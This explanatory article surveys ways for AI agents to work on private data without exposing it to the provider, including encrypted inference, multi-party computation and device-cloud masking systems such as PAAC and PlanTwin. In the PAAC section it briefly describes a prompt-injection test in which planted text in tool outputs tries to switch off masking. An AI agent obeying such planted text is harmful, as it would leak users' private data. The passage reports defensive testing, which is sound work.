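# How AI agents can work on private data without the AI provider seeing it

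## What an AI provider can see when an agent works for a user

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads data, calls tools such as a calendar or a web search, examines the results, and repeats these steps until it has finished a task for its user. The model usually runs in a data centre, and the company that runs it, the provider, receives the text the agent works on. For a personal agent, this text includes messages, appointments, files and account details, and the provider can ordinarily read all of it. Researchers and companies have published several ways to prevent this, which differ considerably in cost and in whom the user still has to trust.

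### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program on the user's machine builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. It sends the prompt to the model for inference, which means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, sometimes after hundreds of calls.

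Each prompt contains the entire previous prompt. Codex resends the history every time so that OpenAI's servers don't have to store it between requests. Anthropic's developer interface also expects the full history with each request, according to *Using the Messages API*, although a beta feature lets the server keep a conversation for up to an hour after its last use. So if an agent reads a private message early in a task, it usually sends that message to the provider again at every later step.

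The payload, which is everything a device sends to the cloud model in one request, soon holds far more than the user typed. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of a debugging command that printed a running program's full command line, including a secret access key. The key stayed in the agent's record of the session and went to the provider with every later request. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) links the spread of data to four agent capabilities: using tools, remembering things between sessions, planning in steps the user never sees, and exchanging messages with other agents.

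### One task, step by step

In June 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green used the example of a user who asks an agent to arrange a business dinner for six. The agent has to find an evening when everyone is free, choose a restaurant that suits them all, find and book a table, and tell the guests.

The agent's first message to the provider contains the user's request, the agent's instructions, the list of tools and any facts the agent has stored about the user. Some services collect much more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists contacts, call and message logs, screen content and information from connected apps among the data the company may collect from users of its Gemini assistant.

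To find a free evening, the agent searches the user's calendar and recent messages. The results also go to the provider, including what the other guests wrote about their travel and plans. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) describes this as a continuous flow of personal content off the device. When a user connects a mail account to ChatGPT, the mail does not have to pass through the device. Notebookcheck reported in 2026 that ChatGPT asks for a Gmail permission that covers reading, composing and sending mail. OpenAI tells business customers that the model processes only the snippets it retrieves from a connected file, and that these snippets fall under the same retention settings as anything typed into the chat.

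To choose a restaurant, the agent needs to know what the guests can eat. It searches an old conversation and finds that one guest is allergic to Sichuan pepper. The same search may turn up something the guest said in confidence about their marriage, and once the agent has read it, that is also in the payload sent to the provider. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-disclosure. The term covers information left over from earlier tasks, details irrelevant to the current one, and details more exact than the task requires, such as a street address when a neighbourhood would be enough.

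When the agent searches for a table, some data goes beyond the provider and the companies it hires. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT rewrites the user's request as a search query and sends it to outside search companies, sometimes with the user's general location. ChatGPT may use saved memories to write the query, but it withholds the user's IP address and account information. After seeing the first results, it may send more specific queries. A search company can therefore learn that someone in a certain city wants a table for six and food without Sichuan pepper, while the provider can read the query, the results and the conversations that led to the search.

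Booking the table discloses the most to outsiders. Some of this is unavoidable because the restaurant needs a name, a time and probably the allergy. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that a connected app may receive relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user has turned memory on, relevant memories. The app's operator then handles the data under its own policy. The invitations go to the guests through a mail or calendar company, which can also read them in an ordinary service. Green was concerned about these last steps because hiding the text from the AI provider doesn't limit what the agent sends to everyone else.

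### Why encryption in storage and in transit does not help

Ordinary cloud services encrypt data as it crosses the network and when it is stored on the provider's disks, but neither measure protects the data during inference, when the model processes it. The server has to decrypt the data into plaintext, its readable form, because an ordinary model would return nonsense if given encrypted text. The model then converts the plaintext into tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of words, and does arithmetic on them.

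*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of its cloud service for AI requests from iPhones and other devices, explains that end-to-end encryption cannot protect a request to a large cloud model because the server must read the request to process it. End-to-end encryption works for messages because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, and the server that passes the messages along does not need to read them. With an agent, the server is the recipient. Anthropic tells users of its consumer products that it encrypts their data in transit and at rest, but this does not prevent Anthropic itself from reading the data, so the same page also sets out when its employees may open a conversation.

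### Four protections that are easy to confuse

Some providers promise not to keep a customer's data after processing a request, which is usually called zero data retention (ZDR). This limits how long the provider has the data, but the plaintext still passes through the provider's servers, and the provider could read it there. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI makes this promise to eligible business customers for their prompts and the model's responses. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and a customer needs its approval to get ZDR. Some features store data even under ZDR, and OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse material. It also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular models for particular customers, with written notice. Providers disagree about whether they can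 offer ZDR safely for their strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required 30 days' retention from business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Anthropic promises that its employees will not look at users' conversations, except when a user agrees to share one as feedback or when the company is enforcing its usage policy. Google makes no such promise for Gemini. It tells users that human reviewers read some chats, warns them not to enter anything confidential, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. OpenAI states that it does not train its general models on data it accesses directly from connected Google apps, but this does not limit its ability to read that data.

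A technical barrier takes away a provider's means of reading user data. Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of its Private Cloud Compute servers, so an administrator has no tool for reading a request. A user who cannot inspect the servers would still have to take Apple's word that these features are missing.

When outsiders can check the barrier that keeps a provider from seeing user data, they have evidence that it works. The main way to check is remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running. The user's device verifies this statement before sending any data. Apple also publishes its software for researchers to examine and lists the versions in a public transparency log, which it can add to but cannot quietly delete from. Apple argues that without such a mechanism, outsiders generally cannot confirm that a cloud service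 isn't logging what it promised not to log.

### Whom a design may have to resist

Most research papers assume an honest-but-curious provider. Seeam and colleagues define it as one that carries out the task faithfully but sees the payload and its metadata, such as when it arrived, and may learn what it can from them. Xia and Park make the same assumption and add that the provider may keep what it receives. Such a provider is easier to defend against than one that alters the service to learn more.

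Individual employees and intruders pose a different risk. Apple points out that administrators often get sweeping access during an outage and could accidentally copy user data while backing up a live server. A dishonest administrator could misuse that access deliberately, and criminals such as ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' passwords to get it. A policy restrains honest employees but not intruders, who can be stopped only if the access does not exist.

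Courts and governments can compel a provider to hand over the data it has, and Google lists legal requests among its reasons for processing Gemini data. Zero data retention (ZDR) gives some protection against demands for old conversations, because the provider has little to hand over, but it would not help against an order to start recording.

Such an order would make the provider the hardest opponent on the list, one that changes its own software. The change need not be malicious, as in Apple's example of a routine update that adds logging and happens to capture private text. An inspection at launch gives little protection against this opponent, so the user's device has to check which version is running each time it sends data.

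### Four families of design

Encrypted computation lets a server work on data it cannot read. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the user's device encrypts the request, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and the server returns a result that only the user's key can decrypt. The protection relies on mathematics rather than the provider's good behaviour, but the computation is far slower than ordinary inference.

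A device-cloud split divides the work between two models. The one on the user's device handles the private data, and the stronger one in the cloud does the harder reasoning. For the dinner, the cloud model could write a short program that looks up and compares each guest's free evenings, and the device could run it on the real calendars. Some designs send the cloud model placeholders such as GUEST_1 instead of the private values.

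Data minimization means sending only the information a task needs, in the least specific form that still works. For example, the provider receives a request for restaurants in one part of the city that avoid a certain spice, but nothing about who is coming or why. The provider can still read whatever it receives, so the protection depends on how well the software on the device selects what to leave out.

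With confidential computing, the user's device still sends the full payload to a large model, but the model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an isolated part of a processor or virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Attestation lets the user's device check that it is connected to a genuine TEE running the expected software. The user has to trust the chip maker and everything that runs inside the TEE.

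### Running everything on the device

The simplest solution is to run the model on the user's own computer, without a provider. No data then leaves the computer for inference, so no provider can retain, leak or hand it over. Apple adds that users control their own devices and that researchers can inspect the hardware and software. The agent still sends out the search query and the booking, as any agent would.

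Running the model on the user's own computer keeps data from the provider but makes the agent less capable. *AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks, from file analysis to software repair, using a PC with an Nvidia RTX 5090, a top-end gaming graphics card. The agent completed 35 tasks with a local model of 27 billion parameters and 50 with DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud. On the tasks that were completed in every setup, the local agent took about seven minutes on average and the cloud agent about two. Of the 527 items marked as sensitive in the task materials, such as private emails and passwords, the cloud agent sent 76% to the provider and the local agent sent none.

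The local agent did best on tasks involving local files, where a personal assistant would spend much of its time, completing 9 of 12. It did worst on complex command-line tasks, completing 4 of 12, while the cloud agent completed 11. When the local agent ran eight tasks at once, it completed only 12 of 60. Repeat runs differed by up to six tasks, so small differences between these figures mean little. The cloud agent used V4 Flash, a light model, so the gap between the local agent and the strongest cloud models is probably larger.

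Han and colleagues also tried two arrangements that combined the local and cloud models. When the local agent led and consulted the cloud model if it needed help, they completed 44 tasks and exposed 22% of the sensitive items. When the cloud model led and delegated work to the local one, they completed 39 tasks and exposed 71% of the items.

Few people own such a PC, and phones are much less able to run a capable model. Radovič and colleagues tested models on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. No model with fewer than five billion parameters solved more than 5.9% of the tasks, and those with fewer than two billion solved none. A model with 12 billion parameters solved 73%, but its weights alone take up about six gigabytes of memory even after compression.

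*Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues instead that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal agent does, such as scheduling, summarizing and calling other programs. It cites a model with four billion parameters that performs about as well as one with 671 billion on some benchmarks for finding information. The AppWorld results are evidence against this claim for a task like the dinner, which takes many steps across several apps, but weaker evidence against it for a single summary. Small models are also improving. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the best models a single gaming graphics card could run were only 6 to 12 months behind the best models anywhere.

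### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about private agents comes in eight kinds, including company records such as Google's privacy notice, design documents such as Apple's account of Private Cloud Compute, and experimental results such as the task counts that Han and colleagues report.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantee | Nobody without the key can learn the content, if the stated assumptions hold | Errors in the software, and clues from timing or message size |
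| Experiment | How often a design succeeds and how much it leaks on a given set of tasks | Other tasks, and attackers whom the researchers did not imitate |
| Design document | How the builders intend the system to work | Whether the running system matches the description |
| Laboratory attack | A protection can fail under the conditions of the test | Whether anyone does this outside the laboratory |
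| Audit | What outside experts found in the version they examined | Later versions, and parts outside the audit's scope |
| Incident | A failure happened in a real service | How many failures went unnoticed or unreported |
| Company record | What a company has publicly committed itself to | Whether it keeps to it |
| Argument | A conclusion follows from certain premises | Whether the premises are true |

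## Computing on encrypted data: the strongest guarantee and its cost

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the server never has to decrypt the prompt. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chillotti, 2025) traces the idea to a 1978 proposal by Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos. Cryptographers had schemes that allowed only some operations on encrypted data until Craig Gentry built the first fully homomorphic one in 2009.

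### Adding two numbers the server cannot read

Suppose a user wants a server to add two private amounts, $12 and $30. The toy scheme below follows the formula for CKKS in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026). Most recent research on encrypted language models uses this form of FHE. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. The user's secret key is 7.

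1. The device multiplies both amounts by 10, which gives 120 and 300 and leaves room for small errors in the last digit.
2. For each amount it picks a random number, say 345 and 218, and a small random error, say +1 and −2.
3. To encrypt the first amount, it calculates 120 + 1 − (345 × 7) = −2,294, which is 706 modulo 1,000. It sends the server the pair (345, 706). The same calculation turns the second amount into (218, 772).
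4. The server adds the pairs. The first numbers give 563, and the second give 1,478, or 478 modulo 1,000. It returns (563, 478).
5. The device multiplies 563 by its key and adds 478, which gives 4,419, or 419 modulo 1,000. It divides by 10, rounds, and gets 42.

The server has handled only numbers that look random. If it guessed that the key was 8, the first pair would decrypt to about 47 instead of 12, and nothing in the pair would show that the guess was wrong.

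Anyone could break the toy scheme by trying all 1,000 keys. Real schemes use long polynomials for the key and the random numbers. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and a modulus of about 530 digits. At this size, the best known attacks would need around 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Each ciphertext, or encrypted block, holds 32,768 values, and the server can add or multiply all of them in one operation.

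Without the small errors, someone who knew a few of the original values could find the key with ordinary algebra. The errors turn that algebra into a problem called ring learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer to solve. Nobody has proved this, so the security guarantee depends on an assumption.

Multiplication is harder than addition. The product of two ciphertexts contains the square of the secret key, so the server needs extra keys from the user, called evaluation keys, to turn the product back into an ordinary pair. Multiplying also shrinks the modulus. In the toy example, both amounts carry a scaling factor of 10, so their product carries a factor of 100. The server corrects this by dividing everything by 10, which reduces the modulus from 1,000 to 100. After a limited number of multiplications, the modulus is too small for another, and the server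 has to refresh the ciphertext with a procedure called bootstrapping. This restores the modulus without decrypting anything, but Park and colleagues describe it as the most computationally demanding component of CKKS.

### Which parts of a language model are expensive

The steps that take the least computation are those that run on the user's device instead of the server. In the system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, the device splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the list of numbers that represents each one, encrypts those numbers and sends them to the server.

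Most of the model's arithmetic then consists of multiplying these encrypted numbers by its weights. The server has the weights unencrypted, so each multiplication takes relatively little computation. But the server must first convert the weights into a form that fits the ciphertexts, and an 8-billion-parameter model has many weights to convert. When Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier design to Llama 3 8B, this conversion became the main bottleneck in these steps. Their own design reuses converted weights. It took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 1,652 seconds for the earlier design.

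Each multiplication in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others, takes more computation because both numbers are encrypted. The number of token pairs also grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Models use functions that involve division, exponentials or square roots to keep values in range and to turn attention scores into proportions. These functions suit CKKS least because it can only add and multiply, so the server replaces each one with a polynomial that approximates it over a chosen range of inputs. A wider range generally needs a higher-degree polynomial, which means more multiplications in a row and more bootstrapping. Language models need a wide range because they produce a few values far larger than the rest. Park and colleagues reduced these outliers by putting fixed tokens before the prompt and by rotating the model's internal coordinates,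 which spreads one large value over many smaller ones.

Moving data around also takes a lot of computation. To combine two values stored at different positions in a ciphertext, the server has to rotate the whole block. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) identifies these rotations and the deep polynomial calculations as the reasons FHE is poorly suited to the design of language models.

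### Dividing the data among servers

Secure multi-party computation hides data by splitting it. The device could split $12 into 345 and 667, which add up to 12 modulo 1,000, and $30 into 218 and 812. One server receives 345 and 218 and returns 563. Another receives 667 and 812 and returns 479. The device adds the two results and again gets 42. Each server receives only random numbers, but if the two combined their numbers, they could recover both amounts.

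This already works in practice for small calculations. MRMCD's *Computing on Stuff That You Don't Even Know* (2026), the description of a conference talk, mentions an analysis of the gender pay gap, studies of patient data and a sugar beet auction. Language models are much harder because the servers have to exchange messages to multiply their shares, although they can add them separately. Fan and colleagues identify this traffic as one of the main sources of overhead in such systems, although researchers have used them with models as large as LLaMA-7B. *MPCFormer* (2022), an early attempt to keep both the user's data and the model's weights private, reported that directly adapting a model to the method drastically reduced its performance. The researchers instead trained an approximate model that suited the method better.

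SPRINT, a 2026 system by Capano and colleagues, combines multi-party computation with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares several private inference designs, SPRINT adds the noise to gradients, the signals that adjust a model during training. The model therefore needs fine-tuning before anyone can use it, which is an obstacle for a provider that updates its models often. After fine-tuning, several servers that do not collude run the model on shares of the user's data. *OpenPcc* also describes the performance overhead of SPRINT and comparable FHE work as too high for production.

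For a personal agent, the assumption that the companies won't collude may be a bigger problem than speed. The provider would need at least one independent company to run part of every request, and users would have to believe that the companies stayed independent. A court with power over all of them could still order them to combine their shares. FHE avoids this assumption because it needs only one server, which never has the key.

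### How fast encrypted models have become

Speeds have improved quickly, largely through better software. Park and colleagues report that an earlier FHE system, THOR, took 602 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a small model that analyses text but does not write it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.6 seconds for the same model on one A100, the type of GPU that THOR used. *OpenPcc* states that THOR generates about 0.2 tokens per second, but this seems to be the rate at which THOR reads them.

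In November 2026, Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography laboratory in Leuven, released a public preview of an encrypted chat model, Bel-0. It runs Llama 3.1 8B under FHE on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The model starts answering within five seconds, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026).

| System | Model | Encrypted prompt | GPUs | Time to process the prompt | Time per output token |
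|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | 33 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s | Not reported |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 85 s | Not reported |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 22 s | Not reported |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 128 tokens | 8 B200 | Under 5 s | About 0.6 s |

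De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, claims that Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. The table isn't enough to verify this, because the systems ran on different GPUs and two of the three research groups timed only prompt processing. It does show that extra GPUs bring limited gains. You et al. processed the prompt about four times faster with eight GPUs than with one, partly because long chains of bootstrapping steps have to run one after another.

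### What Bel-0 can and cannot do

Belfort's *Current limitations* reports that Bel-0 generates 1.7 tokens per second, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. A prompt is limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, and the prompt and answer together are limited to 513 tokens. Bel-0 cannot take follow-up questions, because it keeps no history between requests. It serves one user at a time, which makes each request expensive.

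Belfort estimates that several users sharing a B200 GPU could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar*, a model almost nine times larger costs $0.07 per million tokens to run without encryption on the same kind of GPU. The two companies may count tokens and costs differently, so the ratio of about 5,000 is only a rough guide. The ratio would probably be higher for models of equal size.

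The preview does not yet give users the privacy it is meant to demonstrate. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed it used to generate that key, so anyone who obtained an encrypted prompt could decrypt it. This contradicts De Poorter's statement that only the user holds the key needed to read an answer. On the chat page, Belfort suggests sensitive topics to try, such as lab results and client portfolios, but tells visitors not to submit real sensitive data.

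Belfort says it chose a shared key to keep the preview simple, and that testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. But with individual keys, each user would have to upload about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys once, which takes two hours on a 50-megabit connection, and the server would have to store them.

### What the guarantee covers

When only the user has the key, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) protects the prompt, the answer and everything the server calculates in between. A curious employee, an intruder or a court that seizes the server's data gets only ciphertext. FHE is the strongest protection available for content during inference because the user does not have to trust the provider's policies or the maker of its chips.

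The guarantee does not cover metadata. Belfort acknowledges that a request's timing, origin and size remain visible to the server. Fan and colleagues treat the prompt's length as public and exclude side channels, such as timing, from their analysis. The software on the user's device also handles the plaintext and the key, so a flaw in it could expose all the data.

The quality of the answer is limited more by the model than by the approximations used to run it on encrypted data. Belfort concedes that Llama 3.1 8B falls far short of the strongest models in reasoning and knowledge. The approximations seem to do little harm, as You and colleagues measured a relative error of about 0.035% in the model's final internal values. But Fan and colleagues warn that an unusual prompt could produce values outside the range for which they designed their polynomials, so they add safety margins and checks.

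A dishonest server could also run a different model than the user asked for and return a validly encrypted result. Belfort points out that conventional AI services don't prove which model they ran either. But the risk is greater for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent acts on what it receives. The server could return a tool call that sends private files to an outsider, and if the user's device carried it out, it would expose the data the encryption had protected. Even with an honest server, FHE doesn't protect what the agent later tells a search company or a restaurant.

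### Whether long agent tasks are within reach

On its published figures, Bel-0 is not practical for agents. An agent resends its growing history at every step, but Bel-0's 128-token prompt would barely hold the user's request and a few tool descriptions. Even without that limit, Bel-0 would take almost an hour to generate 100 tool calls of 50 tokens each.

Computing time rises steeply with prompt length. You et al. needed 22 seconds for 128 tokens on eight GPUs. If the time grew only in proportion to length, 10,000 tokens of mail and calendar entries would take about 28 minutes, but the time spent on attention grows faster than that. A server could avoid reprocessing the whole history at each step by storing encrypted intermediate results for earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. Belfort already does this within a single answer, but the cache has to stay in GPU memory and grows with every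 token, which is one reason for Bel-0's length limit.

Park and colleagues partly avoid the problem by encrypting only the private part at the end of a long prompt. An agent's standing instructions and tool list need not be secret, so they can stay unencrypted. The method helps less as the task goes on, because anything the model computes from a private message must also stay encrypted, and the private part of the history keeps growing.

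Single, short jobs are more realistic. Belfort suggests classifying documents, extracting fields or summarizing records overnight, and an agent could hand over one such step when the delay doesn't matter. But a user with a top-end gaming PC could run a model three times the size of Bel-0 at home, as Han and colleagues did, and complete whole tasks in minutes, so encrypted inference would mainly help people without such a machine. Belfort plans models of 27 and 70 billion parameters, and aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029, using chips it hasn't built yet.

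## Experiments in which a cloud model plans and the device holds the private values

With a device-cloud split, the cloud model works on plaintext. This avoids the extra computation of encrypted inference, but the device has to keep private values out of what it sends. In the published experiments, the cloud model plans from an abstract view of the task, while the device runs the tools on the real values and checks the results. This can work because a plan usually depends much more on the type of each value than on the value itself.

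Systems differ in how they divide work between the cloud model and the device. In MinionS, an earlier system, a small local model follows the cloud model's instructions to extract information from documents, and the cloud model combines the results. In Radovič and colleagues' system, the cloud model writes the agent's program, and a small local model reads the raw data when the program runs. The local model answers one question at a time about a limited piece of data, which small models do reliably. Apple also divides work between phone and cloud, but relies on protected hardware for the cloud part.

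### One turn in PAAC

*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Alice, who has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. She wants to know what will be left. One turn goes as follows:

1. A small language model on the device proposes what to hide, following a checklist that the user can edit. It labels the first amount BALANCE and the second RENT.
2. The device checks that putting the real values back would reproduce the original question exactly. If not, it keeps only the labels whose values really occur in the text. Ordinary search-and-replace code then makes the substitutions and records them in a table called the registry.
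3. The cloud model receives the question with placeholders and plans a subtraction, subtract(BALANCE, RENT).
4. The device restores the real amounts, runs the calculation and gets $234.
5. The device model judges whether the step worked and writes a short summary. The device masks the summary in the same way, including any new private values, and sends it to the cloud model.

The task ends when both models agree that it is finished, or after ten steps. The device then writes the final answer using the real values.

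The small language model only proposes what to mask, and code does the masking. A model that rewrote the whole text could garble a booking reference and make the tool call fail. The registry never deletes an entry, so once the device has recognized a value, it masks that value for the rest of the task, even if the model later overlooks it. The small model made mistakes, such as losing a currency sign, which can cause errors in the plan but don't expose values already in the registry.

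The device can replace a placeholder with the private value only if the cloud model returns the placeholder intact. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) introduces a benchmark for whether models do this, using Russian and English documents. It also counts placeholders that the models invent, which correspond to no real value.

### Why altered numbers work less well

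A device can also hide a number by adding random noise to it, but Yuan and colleagues explain why this causes trouble for an agent. Suppose the device sends the cloud model a message that Alice has $1,500 and owes $980. The model may subtract these itself and answer $520. The device has a record that 1,500 stands for 1,234 and 980 for 1,000, but it has no entry for 520, so it cannot recover the right answer. If the device sends the placeholders BALANCE and RENT instead, the model has no numbers to subtract and must leave the calculation to the device.

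On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an agent given noisy numbers solved between 62% and 70% of the problems, depending on the amount of noise. To reach that, the agent had to run every calculation twice, once on the noisy numbers and once on the real ones, and the model had to be instructed not to reason with the noisy values. Without the second run, the agent solved about 3% at best. The same cloud model solved 86% with simple placeholders, and PAAC solved 99%.

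Noise did much less damage in puzzles about family relationships, where the private values were names. Realistic substitutes may therefore be more useful for names than for numbers. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) uses a key to choose such substitutes, so the text still reads naturally. It protected 67% of the items in a category that included times, ages and relative dates, and at least 99.4% in every other category. These figures count only items that the software had detected.

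### How well PAAC completed tasks

Yuan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on the device side and Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud. They tested PAAC on 50 airline and 115 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench and on 20 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require searching the web and reading files. On the customer-service tasks, the strictest privacy setting covered names, contact details, dates, order numbers, products and prices.

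The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and, in brackets, the percentage of private items that reached the cloud model under the strictest setting. PAPILLON and PRISM are earlier device-cloud methods that the researchers adapted for agents. In PAPILLON, the device model rewrites the whole request, while PRISM adds noise.

| Arrangement | Airline | Retail | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device model alone | 49 | 38 | 5 |
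| Cloud model alone, nothing masked | 89 | 60 | 48 |
| PAAC, nothing masked | 85 | 90 | 58 |
| Cloud model with fixed masking patterns | 67 (50) | 28 (52) | 23 (15) |
| PAPILLON | 55 (94) | 40 (96) | 35 (87) |
| PRISM | 48 (56) | 11 (55) | 17 (47) |
| PAAC, strictest masking | 64 (16) | 59 (16) | 32 (20) |

According to the paper's summary, PAAC is 15–36% more accurate than earlier device-cloud methods and leaks two to six times less. The accuracy range is hard to reconcile with the scores. Averaged over all privacy settings, the best version of PAAC beat the best earlier method by 11 percentage points on the airline tasks, 27 on GAIA and 38 on the retail tasks.

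With the strictest masking, PAAC scored 25 points lower than an unprotected cloud agent on the airline tasks, 17 points lower on GAIA and about the same on the retail tasks. The retail result understates the effect of masking, because PAAC without masking scored 30 points higher than the cloud agent on those tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute this lead to the device model, which checks each step and condenses the results. A better comparison is between PAAC with and without masking, where masking lowered scores by 21 to 31 points.

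How much masking lowers accuracy may depend on how the cloud model plans. In a version of PAAC that works on several parts of a task at once, the GAIA score stayed at 60% under the strictest masking. That score is only 12 of 20 tasks, so the result needs a larger test.

Masking also prevents the cloud model from using what it learned in training about the masked values. If the device replaced the city in the dinner example with CITY_1, the model could still plan a restaurant search, but it couldn't suggest a suitable neighbourhood from memory. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that PAAC therefore depends on good tools.

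In the main tests, the device model ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU. On an Apple M4 Pro, a chip for personal computers, a compressed version used 7.5 gigabytes of memory and took about 45 seconds per airline or GAIA task. On the airline tasks, it spent most of this time masking the first message, which contained the customer's full record. A good laptop could handle this, but it would be a heavy load for most phones.

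### What the device fails to mask

If the device model doesn't recognize an item as private, the device sends it to the provider unchanged. Yuan and colleagues use this to show that if a message contains *n* private items and the device finds a share *r* of them, at least (1 − *r*) × *n* items reach the provider on average. A device that finds 90 of 100 items lets at least 10 through, however well it protects the others.

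On AI4Privacy, a collection of texts with labelled personal data, PAAC let through 9.7% of the personal items, the lowest share of any method compared. The share was higher for the items that vary most in form, at 15% of names and 23% of credentials such as passwords. Matching fixed patterns sometimes worked better. On a set of trivia questions where the private items were the subjects of the questions, PAAC let through 42% of them and fixed patterns let through 6%.

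The leakage figures for the agent tasks probably understate how much a personal agent would leak. Three language models listed the private items in each request, and a program searched the outgoing text for exact matches, so a paraphrase would not count as a leak. The list also left out values that first appeared in a tool's output, where a personal agent finds most of a user's private data.

The device can also mask too much. In one GAIA example, the registry listed the words "bird", "camera" and "highest" as numbers. Yuan and colleagues accept such errors because an unnecessary placeholder only makes the task harder, while failing to mask a private value reveals it to the provider irreversibly.

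Text placeholders don't protect private information in pictures, which matters for agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen. *CAPED* (2026) points out that contact photos, recommendation thumbnails and health charts can reveal private information even after the device has masked the text. It therefore selects which parts of the screen to release based on what the task needs. *MaskClaw* (2026) makes a similar selection on the user's side before sending any raw screenshot.

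An attacker might also try to switch the masking off through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. When Yuan and colleagues planted such text in tool outputs, at most 0.2% of private items leaked. When the attacker knew the device model's instructions, the model rejected only 16% of the attempts in one test, but the masking step caught the rest. The researchers ran these tests on maths problems, family puzzles and trivia, which are simpler than most agent tasks.

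### PlanTwin: describing files without sending them

PAAC sends the user's text with the private parts replaced. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sends a structured description of the user's files, with none of their original text. In its main example, a developer wants a security review of an authentication module and a comparison with the payment module. The project contains source code, live access keys and a history with the developers' names.

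The cloud model receives descriptions of two code files, one with the role "authentication module" and the other with the role "payment module". It also sees that there is a container of secrets and how the items depend on each other. Each description uses a fixed set of fields with coarse values, such as small, medium or large for a file's size. The model then chooses from a list of permitted operations, such as a security audit. The gatekeeper, a program on the device, checks each operation, runs it on the real files and returns a similarly coarse description of the result. The gatekeeper can also ask the user to approve a risky step.

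Several harmless details can together identify a file, so PlanTwin gives each file a disclosure budget. Revealing the file's type uses 0.5 points, its role 2 points and each link to another file 3 points. The gatekeeper withholds any detail that would exceed the budget.

Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 synthetic tasks in ten fields, including software repair, document review and database administration. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by comparing its operations with the expected ones. The score measures the quality of the plan, not whether the task was completed.

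| Cloud model | Score with the original files | Score with PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.689 |

The loss from hiding the files ranged from about 1% with MiniMax to 17% with Gemini. The paper's headline figure of less than 2.2% compares PlanTwin with versions of itself that skip some of the masking, so it doesn't measure this loss. The best local model scored 0.567 without help from the cloud. Deleting recognizable personal data from the files gave a score of 0.887 with Kimi, but 16.5% of the sensitive items still reached the cloud. In coding tasks, this method missed 88% of the sensitive items, mostly secrets embedded in code.

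PlanTwin sent none of the sensitive items, but the descriptions it sent could often be matched to the original files. In a separate test, an attacker who had a list of 15 candidate files and used all the main fields identified the right file 94% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. With 30 candidates, accuracy was still above 88%. The researchers ran this test without the disclosure budget, so it shows that a limit is necessary but not how well theirs works. Cutting the budget to a quarter also reduced the planning score from about 0.80 to 0.51.

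The budgets also ran out over time. In a run of 58 consecutive tasks without a budget reset, the average score hardly changed, but the score for coding tasks fell from 0.75 to 0.52. A personal agent goes back to the same mailbox and calendar every day, so it would either run out of budget or need regular resets, and each reset would let the provider learn more.

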